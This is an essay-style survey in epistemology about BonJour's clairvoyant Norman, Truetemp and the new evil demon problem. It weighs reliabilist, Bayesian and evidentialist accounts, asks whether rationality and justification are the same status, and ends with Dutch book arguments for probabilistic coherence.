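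We can add this to the earlier model of Norman, again with invented figures. Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.5 that he is clairvoyant. The probability of reaching adulthood without noticing any signs is 1% if he has the power and 99% if he does not. Conditionalizing on the absence of signs gives:

P(power | no signs) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.01

His credence that the President is in New York should then be only about 0.03. Without this evidence it would have been about 0.5.

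Goldman's reply also helps with the Norman who is confident of his power. If that Norman started with a credence of 0.95, the absence of signs should have lowered it to 0.16. If he is still at 0.95, he has failed to conditionalize, and even a subjective Bayesian can criticize him without restricting priors. But this depends on the 1% figure, which is also one of Norman's own credences, and he might set it higher if he thinks clairvoyance is hard to notice.

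| Probability of no signs if he has the power | Credence in the power, starting from 0.5 | Credence in the power, starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.94 |

Norman should believe his hunch only if his credence that he has clairvoyant power is at least about 0.907. He reaches that credence only if he began nearly sure of the power and expected it to leave few signs. Anyone who calls him irrational even then has to criticize his priors.

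A more serious gap in Goldman's reasoning is that the power might be new. If Norman became clairvoyant this morning, he would expect to have seen no signs of it before today, so their absence is no evidence that he lacks the power. Truetemp is in much the same position when he leaves the hospital. In Beddor's version, he suddenly has the thought that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. Beddor thinks Truetemp also has counter-evidence, but of a different kind: it is very unlikely that anyone has put a device in his head, and ordinary people cannot tell the temperature that precisely.

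To test whether counter-evidence is the problem with Norman's belief, Beddor imagines a Norman who has not had time to acquire any. Baby Norman, lying in his crib, sees his mother standing over him, hears the dog barking, and comes to believe by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to call the clairvoyant belief justified, and it does not seem irrational to him. He accepts that some readers will still find it worse than the baby's visual beliefs, but he thinks there is at least an important difference between the baby and the adult.

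The Bayesian model does not predict Beddor's verdict. If we remove the counter-evidence and start with a credence of 0.5 in the power, that credence stays at 0.5, because a lack of evidence against the power is not evidence for it. A hunch then deserves a credence of only about 0.5. But Baby Norman has not checked his eyesight either, so anyone who condemns his belief about his father on these grounds should also condemn his belief that his mother is there. A Bayesian could say that it is reasonable for babies to start with a high credence in whatever strikes them forcefully, but that would make the baby's clairvoyant belief reasonable as well as his visual one.

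### What adults know about human powers

Moon, in *How to Use Cognitive Faculties You Never Knew You Had*, agrees that Norman has a defeater but argues that it comes from what every adult knows about people. We know roughly what we can see and in what conditions, and we know that nobody has X-ray vision. When Norman notices that he believes the President is in New York, he should wonder how he could know this and doubt that the belief was reliably formed. He should do so even if he acquired his power this morning, so Moon can explain the cases that Goldman's argument about missing signs does not cover.

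Moon relies on the general principle that a belief is unjustified if, given what the person already believes or knows, she should doubt or deny that she formed it reliably. In his example, Paula has taken a drug and knows that 99% of people who take it hallucinate guitars. The drug does not affect her, and she sees a real guitar. Moon thinks her belief that it is a guitar is unjustified, and that it would still be unjustified if the figure were 50%.

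One could also explain Norman's failure by requiring every believer to have positive evidence that her belief was reliably formed. Norman lacks such evidence, so his case fits both this requirement and Moon's principle. To separate the two, Moon turns to infants. By six months, babies can reach for an object that has gone out of sight, using its earlier speed and path. Moon assumes that a baby of this age who watches a rolling ball knows that it is moving. The baby has few if any beliefs about human powers, so nothing defeats his belief, but he also cannot conclude that his eyesight is reliable. If he is still justified, requiring positive evidence is too strong. Moon reaches the same verdict about a blindfolded baby who grasps for the ball by clairvoyance.

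Palermos (2021), in *System Reliabilism and basic beliefs*, objects that Moon refuses to engage with BonJour's thought experiment, in which Norman has no evidence against his power. Moon acknowledges that he has changed the case to one where Norman is an ordinary adult apart from his clairvoyance, and his explanation works well for that Norman. But if we can imagine an adult who knows nothing about what people can and cannot find out, Moon's principle gives us no reason to call that adult's clairvoyant belief unjustified.

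Moon also describes a case that poses a problem for the simplest version of his view. Jordan grew up in a city and has never seen a dangerous animal, even in pictures. He sees a snake, instinctively believes that it is dangerous, and backs away. He does not know that people can recognise danger in this way, so he seems to have as much reason as Norman to ask how he could know. Yet Moon judges that Jordan knows the snake is dangerous. He suggests that what a person should doubt may depend partly on how her faculties are designed to work, and there is some evidence that humans have a built-in system for detecting snakes.

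Ghijsen (2016) developed this idea into a full account in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically*, which appeals to mechanisms in the mind that monitor our beliefs and weed out false ones. On this account, a belief is justified only if no such mechanism, working properly, would have made the person give it up. Norman's hunch comes from no source he recognises and his other senses do not confirm it, so a properly working monitor would have rejected it. His belief is therefore unjustified even if he has no doubts about it.

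Palermos thinks the account fails if Norman's clairvoyance evolved by natural selection, a possibility Ghijsen raises for a similar character. According to Ghijsen, our senses evolved together with the mechanisms that check them. An evolved power of clairvoyance would therefore come with a monitor that had evolved to accept its outputs. If that monitor did not flag Norman's hunch, it would be working properly, and Norman would be justified after all. The objection does not apply if the power arose by a freak accident, and BonJour never said where it came from.

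### Asking for the right kind of faculty

Other reliabilists look for the fault in the faculty that produces the belief. Jack Lyons suggested in 2009 that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a reliable "primal system". This is roughly a specialised part of the mind that develops through some combination of innate constraints and learning. Truetemp's device is neither innate nor learned. Lyons supposed that Norman's power also had some recent and abnormal cause, such as radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank.

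To support this, Lyons described Nyrmoon, who belongs to an alien species that has evolved reliable clairvoyance, which works by picking up faint energy signals from distant events. Nyrmoon has never thought about whether he is reliable, and one day he has a hunch that his president is in the city of Nu Yark. Lyons found it intuitive that Nyrmoon is justified although Norman is not.

Beddor's counterexample is Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without her family's clairvoyance. An hour later, exposure to radioactive waste happened to give her a clairvoyant power even more reliable than her relatives'. Lyons's theory implies that her beliefs are unjustified because her power has the wrong origin. Beddor thinks they are just as justified as Nyrmoon's.

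Another, simpler explanation of why Nyrmoon seems better off than Norman is that, as Ghijsen noticed, we naturally assume Nyrmoon has used his power many times and knows that others of his kind have it. If we stipulate that he has no such evidence, it is much less obvious that he is justified. The same goes for Noramoon, so we may learn more from both examples about evidence than about the origins of a faculty.

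John Greco's agent reliabilism requires a belief to come from stable, reliable dispositions that belong to the person's cognitive character. A disposition belongs to her character only if it is well integrated with the rest of her mind. One sign of integration is that the disposition produces many beliefs related to her other beliefs, and Norman seems to have had only one hunch. But as Greco acknowledged, we can easily imagine Norman having a hunch every day.

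Another sign is that the person gives up beliefs of this kind when she has evidence against them. Greco and Daniel Breyer used this to distinguish two versions of Norman. One has our evidence against clairvoyance and our habit of respecting such evidence, and they deny that he knows where the President is. The other lacks both, but his clairvoyance is otherwise well integrated with his mind, and they say that he does know. Palermos objects that the first verdict relies on counter-evidence that BonJour excluded, and that the second simply dismisses the intuition BonJour appealed to.

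Palermos uses the idea of integration differently. He argues that a belief is justified only if nothing defeats it and the believer's mind could have produced a defeater. If you seem to hear footsteps in a dark alley, you can turn round and look, and if nobody is there you will discount the sound. Palermos thinks that Norman's clairvoyance is cut off from his senses and memory, so he could never come to doubt it. This would explain why Norman's lack of doubt does not help justify his belief. But Palermos reads a good deal into BonJour's story, which does not rule out that Norman would change his mind if he saw the President on live television in Washington.

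Goldman proposed instead in 1986 that a process must be reliable in "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. One attraction is that a victim of the sceptic's demon can still have justified beliefs, since her senses would be reliable in a normal world. Most of us believe that clairvoyance does not work, so it is unreliable in normal worlds, and Norman is unjustified however well it works for him.

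This makes Goldman's standard look more like the Bayesian one. Whether Norman's belief is justified now depends on how reliable his hunches would be if certain opinions were true, not on how reliable they are. A Bayesian similarly uses expected reliability, but bases it on Norman's opinions, while Goldman used the opinions of people in general. Critics have asked why our general beliefs should have this authority if they might be unjustified.

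The proposal does not help with Truetemp, because people have no general beliefs about thermometers implanted in brains. Some reliabilists instead define normal conditions as those in which a process can fulfil its function. But the surgeon designed Truetemp's device to register the temperature accurately and send the reading to his brain. The device is reliable in conditions where it fulfils that function, so on this definition Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature are again justified.

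### Whether to trust our reactions

Perhaps reliabilists should accept that Norman is justified and explain why he seems not to be. Goldman later suggested that we judge a belief by comparing it with familiar examples of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Norman's and Truetemp's methods do not resemble any of the good examples, so we judge their beliefs unjustified, even though their methods have the reliability that made those examples good. Nagel objects that this should leave us with no opinion about Truetemp rather than a negative one.

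Experiments have also raised doubts about how stable these reactions are. Almost all of this research asks whether Truetemp *knows* the temperature, not whether he is justified or rational. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had just read about someone who clearly does not know. Two further studies, in 2010 and 2012, seemed to confirm the effect.

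Later attempts to reproduce the effect failed. Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, repeated the experiment and did not find it. According to FORRT's *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, participants in that study were about equally likely to attribute knowledge to Truetemp whether they read his story first, after a clear case of knowledge, or after a clear case of its absence. Three replications published in 2023, with enough participants to detect the effect, also did not support the original predictions.

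Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich raised another challenge in 2001, arguing that intuitions about knowledge differ between cultures. Knobe (2021) reviewed the research that followed and argued that philosophical intuitions are on the whole stable across groups of people and situations. Reliabilists therefore cannot dismiss the reaction to Truetemp as an accident of how philosophers present the case, though people who share the reaction can still be wrong about what causes it.

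Nagel makes an argument of this second sort. She notices that the stories describe two stages. Truetemp's device makes him think of a temperature, and then he accepts the thought. Beliefs come forcefully to Amanda, the clairvoyant in BonJour's later version, and then she "generally accepts" them. It is unclear from the stories whether this acceptance is part of how the belief is formed. Nagel argues that reliabilism can be defended on either reading.

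Suppose that the process of forming a belief includes checking a thought before accepting it. When a strange thought occurs to us, we normally check it against whatever else we are aware of, such as where we might have learned it. Truetemp has nothing of this kind to check his thought against, but he accepts it anyway. He would have accepted it even if the device had been reading several degrees too high. Nagel concludes that Truetemp's way of forming beliefs is unreliable as a whole, even though it happens to produce a string of truths. If so, a reliabilist can agree that he is unjustified.

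An opponent could add a safety switch that turns the device off whenever it becomes inaccurate. Nagel replies that this would no longer be acceptance as we know it, which depends on what we are conscious of. Another difficulty for her argument is that most of us would also go on trusting our eyes for a while if they began to mislead us. If that does not make vision unreliable now, it is unclear why it should make Truetemp unreliable.

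On the other reading, Norman forms his belief automatically, and we only imagine what would happen if he stopped to think about it. Nagel agrees that he would be irresponsible to keep the belief after finding no support for it, but she denies that this shows anything wrong with the belief he formed before reflecting. He was not irresponsible to have the hunch, because he could not have avoided it by trying harder. Psychologists have found that people tend to project their own concerns onto others, and Nagel suspects that readers who are scrutinizing Norman's belief judge him as though he were scrutinizing it too.

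This is a good reply to the charge of irresponsibility, but it does not answer the charge of irrationality. Norman's evidence supports a credence of about 0.02 whether or not he thinks about it. In *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism*, Christensen (2007) explains why the two charges are separate. He imagines a clairvoyant who begins to itch unbearably whenever he considers reasons to distrust his power. This man cannot help his belief and deserves no blame for it, but Christensen still regards it as unjustified. He says the same of people who wear foil hats to stop the government from listening to their thoughts.

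Christensen was commenting on Jarrett Leplin, who distinguishes a belief's being justified from a person's being justified in holding it. On Leplin's view, a belief is justified if it was reliably formed, but a person is justified in holding it only if she has good reason to think that the belief is justified in that sense. Norman's belief is therefore justified, but Norman is not justified in holding it. Christensen asks whether Leplin has the right condition for persons. In his example, Howell has good reason to think that trusting the *New York Times* is reliable, and he believes a detail about the weather that he read there. He then learns that the reporter made up the details of that story, but he keeps the belief out of attachment to the paper. He still has reason to trust the general method, but he no longer has good reason to think that the belief is true. If Howell seems as unreasonable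 as Norman, then lacking reasons to think oneself reliable cannot be all that is wrong with such beliefs.

Palermos holds that a belief is irrational only if the person keeps it despite a defeater. Since BonJour's Norman has no defeaters, Palermos concludes that his belief is not irrational, but that it is still unjustified because nothing supports it from Norman's point of view. Moon mentions that Maria Lasonen-Aarnio says nearly the reverse about cases like Paula's. She thinks that a person who ignores a warning about her own reliability can keep her justification, although she is being unreasonable.

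## Whether being rational and being justified are the same

Palermos and Lasonen-Aarnio treat justification and rationality as different statuses, while many epistemologists think they are the same. If they differ, a reliabilist can agree with BonJour that Norman is irrational and still call his belief justified. If they are the same, she has to give up either her theory or BonJour's judgement.

For any belief, we can ask whether a reliable process produced it and whether it seems reasonable from the believer's perspective. The answer can be yes to both questions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

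| | Apparently rational | Apparently irrational |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliably formed** | Ordinary perceiver | Norman |
| **Unreliably formed** | Victim of a deceiving demon | Wishful thinker |

Reliabilists and their critics agree that the ordinary perceiver is justified and the wishful thinker is not. They disagree about Norman, whose belief is reliably formed but seems irrational, and the demon's victim, whose beliefs seem rational but are unreliably formed.

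### The new evil demon problem

In 1983, Lehrer and Cohen argued in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* that reliabilists make the connection between justification and truth too strong. The case of a thinker deceived by the sceptic's evil demon has been a standard objection to reliabilism ever since. Stewart Cohen developed the objection further in 1984.

Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, tells the standard version with two characters. Norma is walking round a park, and her eyes give her mostly true beliefs about it. Vicki has exactly the same experiences and thinks in the same way, but she is floating in a vat, where a supercomputer feeds her these experiences. Her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and she has no way of finding out.

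According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, most epistemologists who have discussed such cases feel that the victim is no less justified than we are. The argument against reliabilism is that Norma's beliefs are justified, so Vicki's are too, but the processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable, so a belief can be justified without being reliably formed.

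BonJour used Norman to argue that reliability is not enough for justification, even when nothing defeats the belief. Cohen used the demon to argue that reliability is not necessary either. The two cases mirror each other when we compare expected with actual reliability, here using invented figures. Suppose Norma and Vicki both give a credence of 0.98 to whatever they seem to see, and expect to be right 98% of the time. Norma is right that often, while Vicki is never right. Both should expect an average Brier score of about 0.02, but Vicki's is 0.96. She does much worse than she should expect, whereas Norman, whose expected reliability was 2% and actual reliability 99%, does much better.

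Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Ernest Sosa called this the "heroic" response, and Graham lists Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor among those who have given it. Philosophers who respond this way usually accept that Vicki is rational and suspect that their critics have mistaken her rationality for justification.

Other reliabilists look for a sense in which Vicki's way of forming beliefs is reliable after all. Goldman's proposal about normal worlds does this, but he abandoned it after two years, partly because of a counterexample. In it, the inhabitants of another world detect "clairvoyance waves" the way we detect light, and their beliefs seem justified even though clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds.

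Sosa suggested that when we call a belief justified, we mean that the process behind it is reliable in our own world. On this view, we can truly say that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham objects that if Vicki called her own beliefs justified, she would be wrong, since her eyes are not reliable in her world.

Tyler Burge instead held that perception justifies beliefs because it is reliable in the conditions in which our perceptual states came to represent what they do, and that it justifies beliefs in other conditions too. Graham agrees with Burge about Vicki, but thinks Burge fails to explain why reliability in one place should justify a belief in another. By analogy, a Scottish banknote's value in Glasgow does not make it worth anything in a New Jersey café.

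Graham's own explanation starts from biological functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts did so, and it can still work properly when surgeons keep it beating in a dish. Similarly, he thinks our perceptual systems have the function of producing mostly true beliefs, and that Vicki's still works properly in the vat. Her beliefs therefore have a lower grade of justification. Norma's have that grade and a higher one, because her perception is also working in the conditions it is suited to.

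This answer is better than Burge's, but Graham accepts that it has a limit. If a creature's perceptual system had never been reliable in any of the conditions that shaped it, her perceptual beliefs would not have even the lower grade, even if her experiences were just like Vicki's and she reasoned just as carefully. Anyone who thinks Vicki is justified because of how things seem to her will think this creature is justified too.

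Goldman tried another approach in 1988, distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is *strongly* justified only if it was reliably formed, and *weakly* justified if the believer is blameless for holding it even though the process behind it was unreliable. Vicki's beliefs are weakly justified. BonJour replied that people judge her to be at least as justified as we are. Blamelessness also seems too easy to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a brainwashed person may be blameless too, yet Vicki's beliefs are epistemically better than that person's.

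### The view that there is only one status

Cohen (1984), in *Justification and truth*, described "reasonable" and "rational" as "virtual synonyms" for "justified". He allowed that reliabilists could use the words differently, but thought rationality was clearly the important concept and the one epistemologists had been discussing all along. On this view, Vicki is justified because she is rational, and Norman is unjustified if he is irrational.

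Cohen argued for this on the grounds that justification is normative. If a person's belief fits her evidence, he said, we should not hold her responsible for circumstances she cannot know about. Anyone who denies that Vicki is justified also seems to need an explanation of where her reasoning goes wrong, and Norma reasons no better at any step.

The weak point in Cohen's argument is the move from responsibility to justification. We often say that a person did something impermissible but excuse her because she could not have known the relevant facts. Permissibility is a normative notion, yet it can depend on facts the person does not know. A reliabilist can say that justification works the same way, so Cohen needs a further reason to think it does not.

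Richard Foley defended a similar view of rationality in the 1980s. He held, roughly, that a belief is epistemically rational for a person if she would think, after careful reflection by her own standards, that holding it is a good way to have true beliefs and avoid false ones. The belief need not be reliably formed, since standards that satisfy her on reflection could still lead her to false beliefs. Vicki is rational on this account, but so is a crank who still accepts his strange standards after scrutinizing them. In this respect, Foley's position resembles subjective Bayesianism. Norman is irrational only if he would himself disapprove of trusting unexplained hunches.

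Siscoe, in *Justification as a Dimension of Rationality*, argues that "rational" and "justified" cannot be synonyms. In his example, Warren counts the ballots in a small town's mayoral election and finds that Naomi won. Greg reads the result in the newspaper. Siscoe thinks Warren is more justified than Greg in believing that Naomi won, but not more rational.

A Bayesian can explain this difference. Suppose Warren's evidence supports a credence of 0.999, Greg's supports 0.98, and each man has exactly the credence his evidence supports. Warren has stronger support, but both have responded perfectly to their evidence. If "more justified" refers to the strength of the support and "more rational" to the quality of the response, the terms have different meanings. But this does not help a reliabilist much with Norman. Warren and Greg both have good evidence as well as reliably formed beliefs, so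 the example gives no reason to think that a belief can be justified without evidence.

### Apparent and objective reasons

A more ambitious way to separate rationality from justification comes from ethics. Sylvan's *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* distinguishes *objective* reasons, which are facts that really count in favour of something, from *apparent* reasons, which may only seem to. Suppose a glass of lemonade contains arsenic, but you have no way of telling. The arsenic is a conclusive reason not to drink the lemonade, but drinking it would not be irrational. If the lemonade were harmless but seemed to contain arsenic, drinking it would be irrational.

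He argues that justification depends on the objective reasons a person possesses, while rationality depends on her apparent reasons. An objective reason for a belief must make the belief objectively more likely to be true. Koplik spots, which appear inside the mouth, are an objective reason to think that a patient has measles. A visitor who sees the spots but knows nothing about measles does not possess that reason. To possess it, he must treat the spots as evidence of measles and get this right through competence, not luck. A person has an apparent reason if something seems to her to be so and she competently treats it as a reason, even if it is not one.

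Sylvan adds two statuses, one more demanding than justification and one less demanding than rationality understood as responding to appearances. The table applies all four to Norman and Vicki.

| Status | What must support the belief | Norman | Vicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | All the objective reasons there are | Yes | No |
| Justification | The objective reasons the person possesses | No | No |
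| Substantive rationality | The person's apparent reasons | No | Yes |
| Structural rationality | The reasons the person believes she has | Depends on his other beliefs | Yes |

Vicki is rational but unjustified, as in the heroic response. Her experiences seem to be good evidence, and she treats them competently, but in the vat they are not reliably connected to the facts. Norman lacks even apparent reasons for his belief, so Sylvan calls him both irrational and unjustified. In Sylvan's version, a justified belief is always rational, so separating the two statuses does not automatically help a reliabilist who wants to call Norman justified.

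But his definitions do not seem to guarantee this. Suppose someone has a good objective reason for a belief and then acquires a misleading reason against it, which is only apparent. Her objective reasons still support the belief, but her apparent reasons, taken together, may now count against it. She would then be justified in believing it but irrational to do so.

Sylvan discusses a case like this, adapted from Christensen. A man is about to take part in an experiment on a drug that makes people bad at simple logic puzzles. He correctly works out that if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then falsely tell him that his coffee contained the drug. He would be irrational to remain just as confident, yet Sylvan doubts that he has lost any of his objective reasons for the answer. If he keeps his belief, he looks like a better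 example than Norman of someone who is justified but irrational, because he at least has a proof.

### Justification as one part of rationality

Siscoe also thinks justification and rationality differ, but he treats justification as one of several ways a belief can be rational. He compares "rational" with "healthy", since a person can have a healthy heart and a broken arm. A belief is *substantively* rational if the believer's evidence supports it, and *structurally* rational if it coheres with her other beliefs. Siscoe proposes that a belief is justified exactly when it is substantively rational, but that it is fully rational only if it is also structurally rational.

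In his example, Jane is good at mathematics and has excellent evidence that she did well in an exam. Her brother keeps telling her that her successes are luck. She knows he has no good grounds for this, but she cannot help thinking that her belief that she did well is irrational. Her belief is justified because her evidence supports it, but it is not fully rational because it clashes with her own view of it as irrational.

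The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would restrict the word "irrational" to clashes of this kind within a person's own outlook. Siscoe tested this against ordinary usage by asking 50 people in the United States about Bill, a baseball fan. Bill's team has won one game of a seven-game series and lost three, but he is sure they will win the series and so infers that they will win the next three games. His beliefs fit together but go against his evidence. 78% called his belief about the next three games irrational, 18% neither rational nor irrational, and 4% rational. This suggests that people call beliefs irrational when they fail to respect the evidence, though it is one small survey about one story.

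The comparison with health also helps explain why "justified but irrational" sounds odd, as Hájek and Lin noticed, without being a contradiction. Siscoe points out that if we say two boxes are identical but different colours, people will take us to mean that they are identical in other respects. Similarly, someone who calls Jane's belief justified but irrational can mean that it fits her evidence but not her other beliefs.

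Whether this applies to Norman depends on what justification is. Siscoe connects it with evidence, and Norman has none. A reliabilist could keep the scheme but say that reliability makes a belief justified. Norman's belief would then be justified but irrational, though the reliabilist would need an independent argument for replacing evidence with reliability.

### Excuses and unreasonable knowledge

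Timothy Williamson sets a much higher standard for justification than reliabilists do. Graham explains that, for Williamson, only beliefs that amount to knowledge are justified. Vicki's beliefs are false, so she doesn't know them and they are not justified. Williamson says that she is blameless, and that internalists have confused blamelessness with justification. His view has a drawback in ordinary cases too, since he must say that the occasional false belief from a good process is unjustified.

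We saw that if Vicki is merely blameless, she is doing no better than a brainwashed person. But an excuse can involve more than blamelessness. Sylvan borrows an example from the legal philosopher John Gardner, in which someone strays onto the set of an action film and defends himself against what looks like a real attack. He has no justification, because nobody is attacking him, but he has an excuse, because he responded competently to how things looked. A person who was insane at the time would instead be blameless because he was not responsible for his actions. If Vicki has the same kind of excuse as the man on the film set, those who deny that she is justified can still explain why she is doing better than the brainwashed person.

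Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's 2010 paper "Unreasonable Knowledge" is about people who are in some ways Vicki's opposites. Suppose a visitor to a gallery sees that a wall is red. A guide she has every reason to trust mistakenly tells her that the wall is white and lit by a red lamp, but she ignores him. Her belief comes from good eyesight in good light, and Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the visitor may still know that the wall is red. Her fault is her general policy of disregarding such warnings, which is bad for anybody who wants knowledge because people who follow it will often keep false beliefs when the warnings are correct.

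Lasonen-Aarnio can therefore explain what is good and bad about the visitor's belief by how well something leads to knowledge or truth. Her eyesight does this well, and her policy about warnings does it badly. Norman's case looks similar, since his clairvoyance is reliable but a general policy of believing unexplained hunches is not. In Vicki's case, trusting her eyes is a good policy that fails because of where she is. This is an attractive way for a reliabilist to accept that a reliably formed belief can be irrational, but it requires a principled way to decide which policy a person is following. For example, Norman's policy is excellent if we describe it as "believe clairvoyant hunches".

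### Rationality as a kind of reliability

If people are reasonable because they follow good policies, rationality itself may be a form of reliability. Hughes develops this idea for people with ordinary mental limitations in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*. He proposes that a belief is rational if and only if the way the person formed it reliably gets things right across some range of possible situations, though he leaves open which situations count.

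Hughes's main examples are about what it is reasonable to expect of people. Suppose your evidence makes the probability of rain in Paris next Wednesday exactly 0.67745. A being with unlimited computing power could reliably work this out, so she can rationally believe it. You could only guess at such a precise figure, so you should settle for a range such as "between 0.5 and 0.8". But Hughes counts some unavoidable errors as irrational. If someone's brain makes him give far too much weight to evidence that favours his existing opinions, he is irrational because he forms his beliefs unreliably.

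This account explains well why different people should believe different things on the same evidence. But if we count clairvoyance as Norman's way of forming his belief, the account implies that he is rational. It also implies that he would be irrational to suspend judgement, since Hughes thinks suspending judgement is rational only when one cannot form a belief reliably. Norman would then be making a mistake if he dismissed his hunch because he had no idea where it came from, which is very hard to accept. Hughes could avoid this result by describing Norman's way of forming beliefs more broadly, and he does favour an approach like Lasonen-Aarnio's, which looks at the dispositions a person shows.

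Whether Vicki's beliefs are rational depends on which situations count. They are irrational if only situations very similar to her own count, since she is in a vat in all of those, but rational if normal situations count. Hughes sets the demon problem aside, so he does not choose between these answers.

### Is the separation more than a defence of reliabilism?

Sylvan (2014), in *On the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality*, acknowledges the suspicion that philosophers distinguish rationality from justification only to protect their theories from counterexamples. He replies that the distinction already exists in ethics, where nobody introduced it to save reliabilism. It is also useful elsewhere in epistemology. Suppose you believe that Elizabeth I was born in 1533, but when someone asks why you believe this, you cannot recall any source and begin to have doubts. It seems irrational to remain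 just as confident, yet it would be surprising if a single question could destroy your justification. Sylvan says that your memory still gives you a good objective reason for the belief, but that this reason is no longer apparent to you.

This is a convincing defence of the distinction, but it does not show that reliabilists are right about which beliefs are justified. Sylvan accepts the distinction and still calls Norman unjustified. To conclude that he is justified, a reliabilist has to argue that a person can be justified without being aware of anything that supports her belief. Goldman's examples of young children and forgotten evidence probably support that claim better than the distinction does.

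The two sides may also mean different things by "justified". *Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* defends a version of this view, on which internalists care about a subjective kind of justification and externalists about an objective kind. On this version, Cohen's demon is no counterexample to externalism. Both sides can agree that Vicki reasons as well as Norma, that Vicki's methods are unreliable and that she knows almost nothing about her surroundings. If they differ only over whether to call her "justified", the remaining dispute is verbal.

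Distinguishing two kinds of justification does not settle the whole dispute. If justification is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when luck does not interfere, it matters whether Norman has it, and we cannot answer that by saying he has one kind but lacks another. Also, if we want true beliefs, it is not obvious why we should care about being rational in a world like Vicki's, where rationality leads only to error.

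Sylvan suggests how someone who thinks that justification and rationality are the same might respond. Suppose a man's partner disguises herself as a stranger to test him, and he goes on a date with the stranger. He cannot defend himself by pointing out that he spent the evening with his partner, because whether he was loyal depends on how things appeared to him. Perhaps accuracy is similar, something to respect and not only to achieve. Vicki respects it by following what seems to be good evidence, even though she never achieves it. Sylvan thinks that anyone who holds this view would have to defend an idea of this kind.

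### Which status should guide belief?

Littlejohn observes in *Reasons and Theoretical Rationality* that the best option is sometimes one that only a fool would choose, because we are ignorant of so much. When philosophers call a decision rational, they usually mean it is wise given how things look to the person making it, whether or not it turns out well. They talk about rational belief in the same way.

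This makes rationality the better guide for someone deciding what to believe. Suppose we advise Vicki to form beliefs only through reliable processes. She can follow this advice only by using the processes that seem reliable on her evidence, so she will go on trusting her eyes. Norman, following the same advice, should ignore his hunch. In practice, each would do what is rational from their own perspective. Actual reliability is a better guide only for someone like BonJour's onlooker, who knows, as Vicki and Norman do not, whether their processes are reliable.

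But some standards of rationality are hard to follow. The precise probability of rain in Paris may depend only on evidence you already have, yet you cannot calculate it. If a standard has to be usable to guide us, we may be unable to follow the Bayesian rules exactly, for much the same reason that Norman cannot use his own reliability.

### Where coherence belongs

Sylvan and Siscoe write about beliefs rather than credences, but the probability axioms fit naturally under what they call structural rationality. Sylvan notes that you can meet a structural demand in more than one way. If your credences in p and not-p are 0.6 and 0.5, you can restore coherence by lowering either of them. Which one you should lower depends on your evidence.

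Conditionalization is harder to classify. It is partly structural, because it connects your new credences with your old ones. But it also requires you to respond to what you have learned, and you cannot escape that requirement by changing some other opinion. Limits on reasonable priors are not structural at all. The Norman who has always been 95% sure of his power is structurally rational, so anyone who calls him irrational must mean that his confidence lacks substantive support.

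If rationality and justification are the same status, coherence can be at most part of it, since someone who is certain of an invasion from space can be perfectly coherent. For Foley, coherence would matter to the extent that a person would, on reflection, see incoherence as a threat to the accuracy of her opinions. Hughes mentions coherence and conditionalization only as standards that philosophers have proposed for ideal thinkers. In one of his examples, Morris rationally believes "p and q" but cannot infer p from it, and Hughes thinks it is rational for him to suspend judgement on p. If believing means having a credence of at least 0.9, Morris is incoherent, because his credence in "p and q" is at least 0.9 and his credence in p is lower. Hughes would therefore allow some incoherent people to be rational.

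Williamson keeps the probability axioms but holds that a person should conditionalize on what she knows, because he equates evidence with knowledge. If Norma knows that she has hands, this is part of her evidence and her credence in it should be 1. Vicki doesn't know that she has hands, so her evidence may include only that she seems to have them, which might support a credence of 0.98. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Silins objects that it is odd that Norma should be more confident than Vicki when everything seems the same to both. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) proposes a compromise in which Norma's evidence includes publicly known facts that Vicki lacks, but evidence is not limited to knowledge, so Vicki can often have justified beliefs too. Bayesians can accept any of these accounts, because the rule for updating on evidence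 does not determine what the evidence is.

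## What probabilistic coherence guarantees and what it leaves open

Coherence is a demanding standard, so Bayesians need to explain why anyone should try to meet it. They usually offer an argument about betting and an argument about accuracy, and one example can illustrate both. Suppose Cleo has a credence of 0.6 that her train will be late (p) and 0.6 that it won't be.

### A sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose Cleo thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a bet that returns $1 if her train is late, and also for a bet that returns $1 if it isn't. She buys both for $1.20. Exactly one pays, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents either way.

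The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if someone's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that obey the axioms. The converse matters because there would be little point in becoming coherent if coherent people were just as exposed to guaranteed losses.

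Cleo can refuse to bet. Alan Hájek also pointed out that incoherent prices guarantee a gain if the bets go the other way. If Cleo sells both bets for a total of $1.20, she pays out only $1. He called this a "Czech book". To stop it from cancelling the original argument, he suggested assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then buy both bets at 40 cents each and make a sure gain of 20 cents. So coherent people can have sure gains too, but only incoherent people face sure losses.

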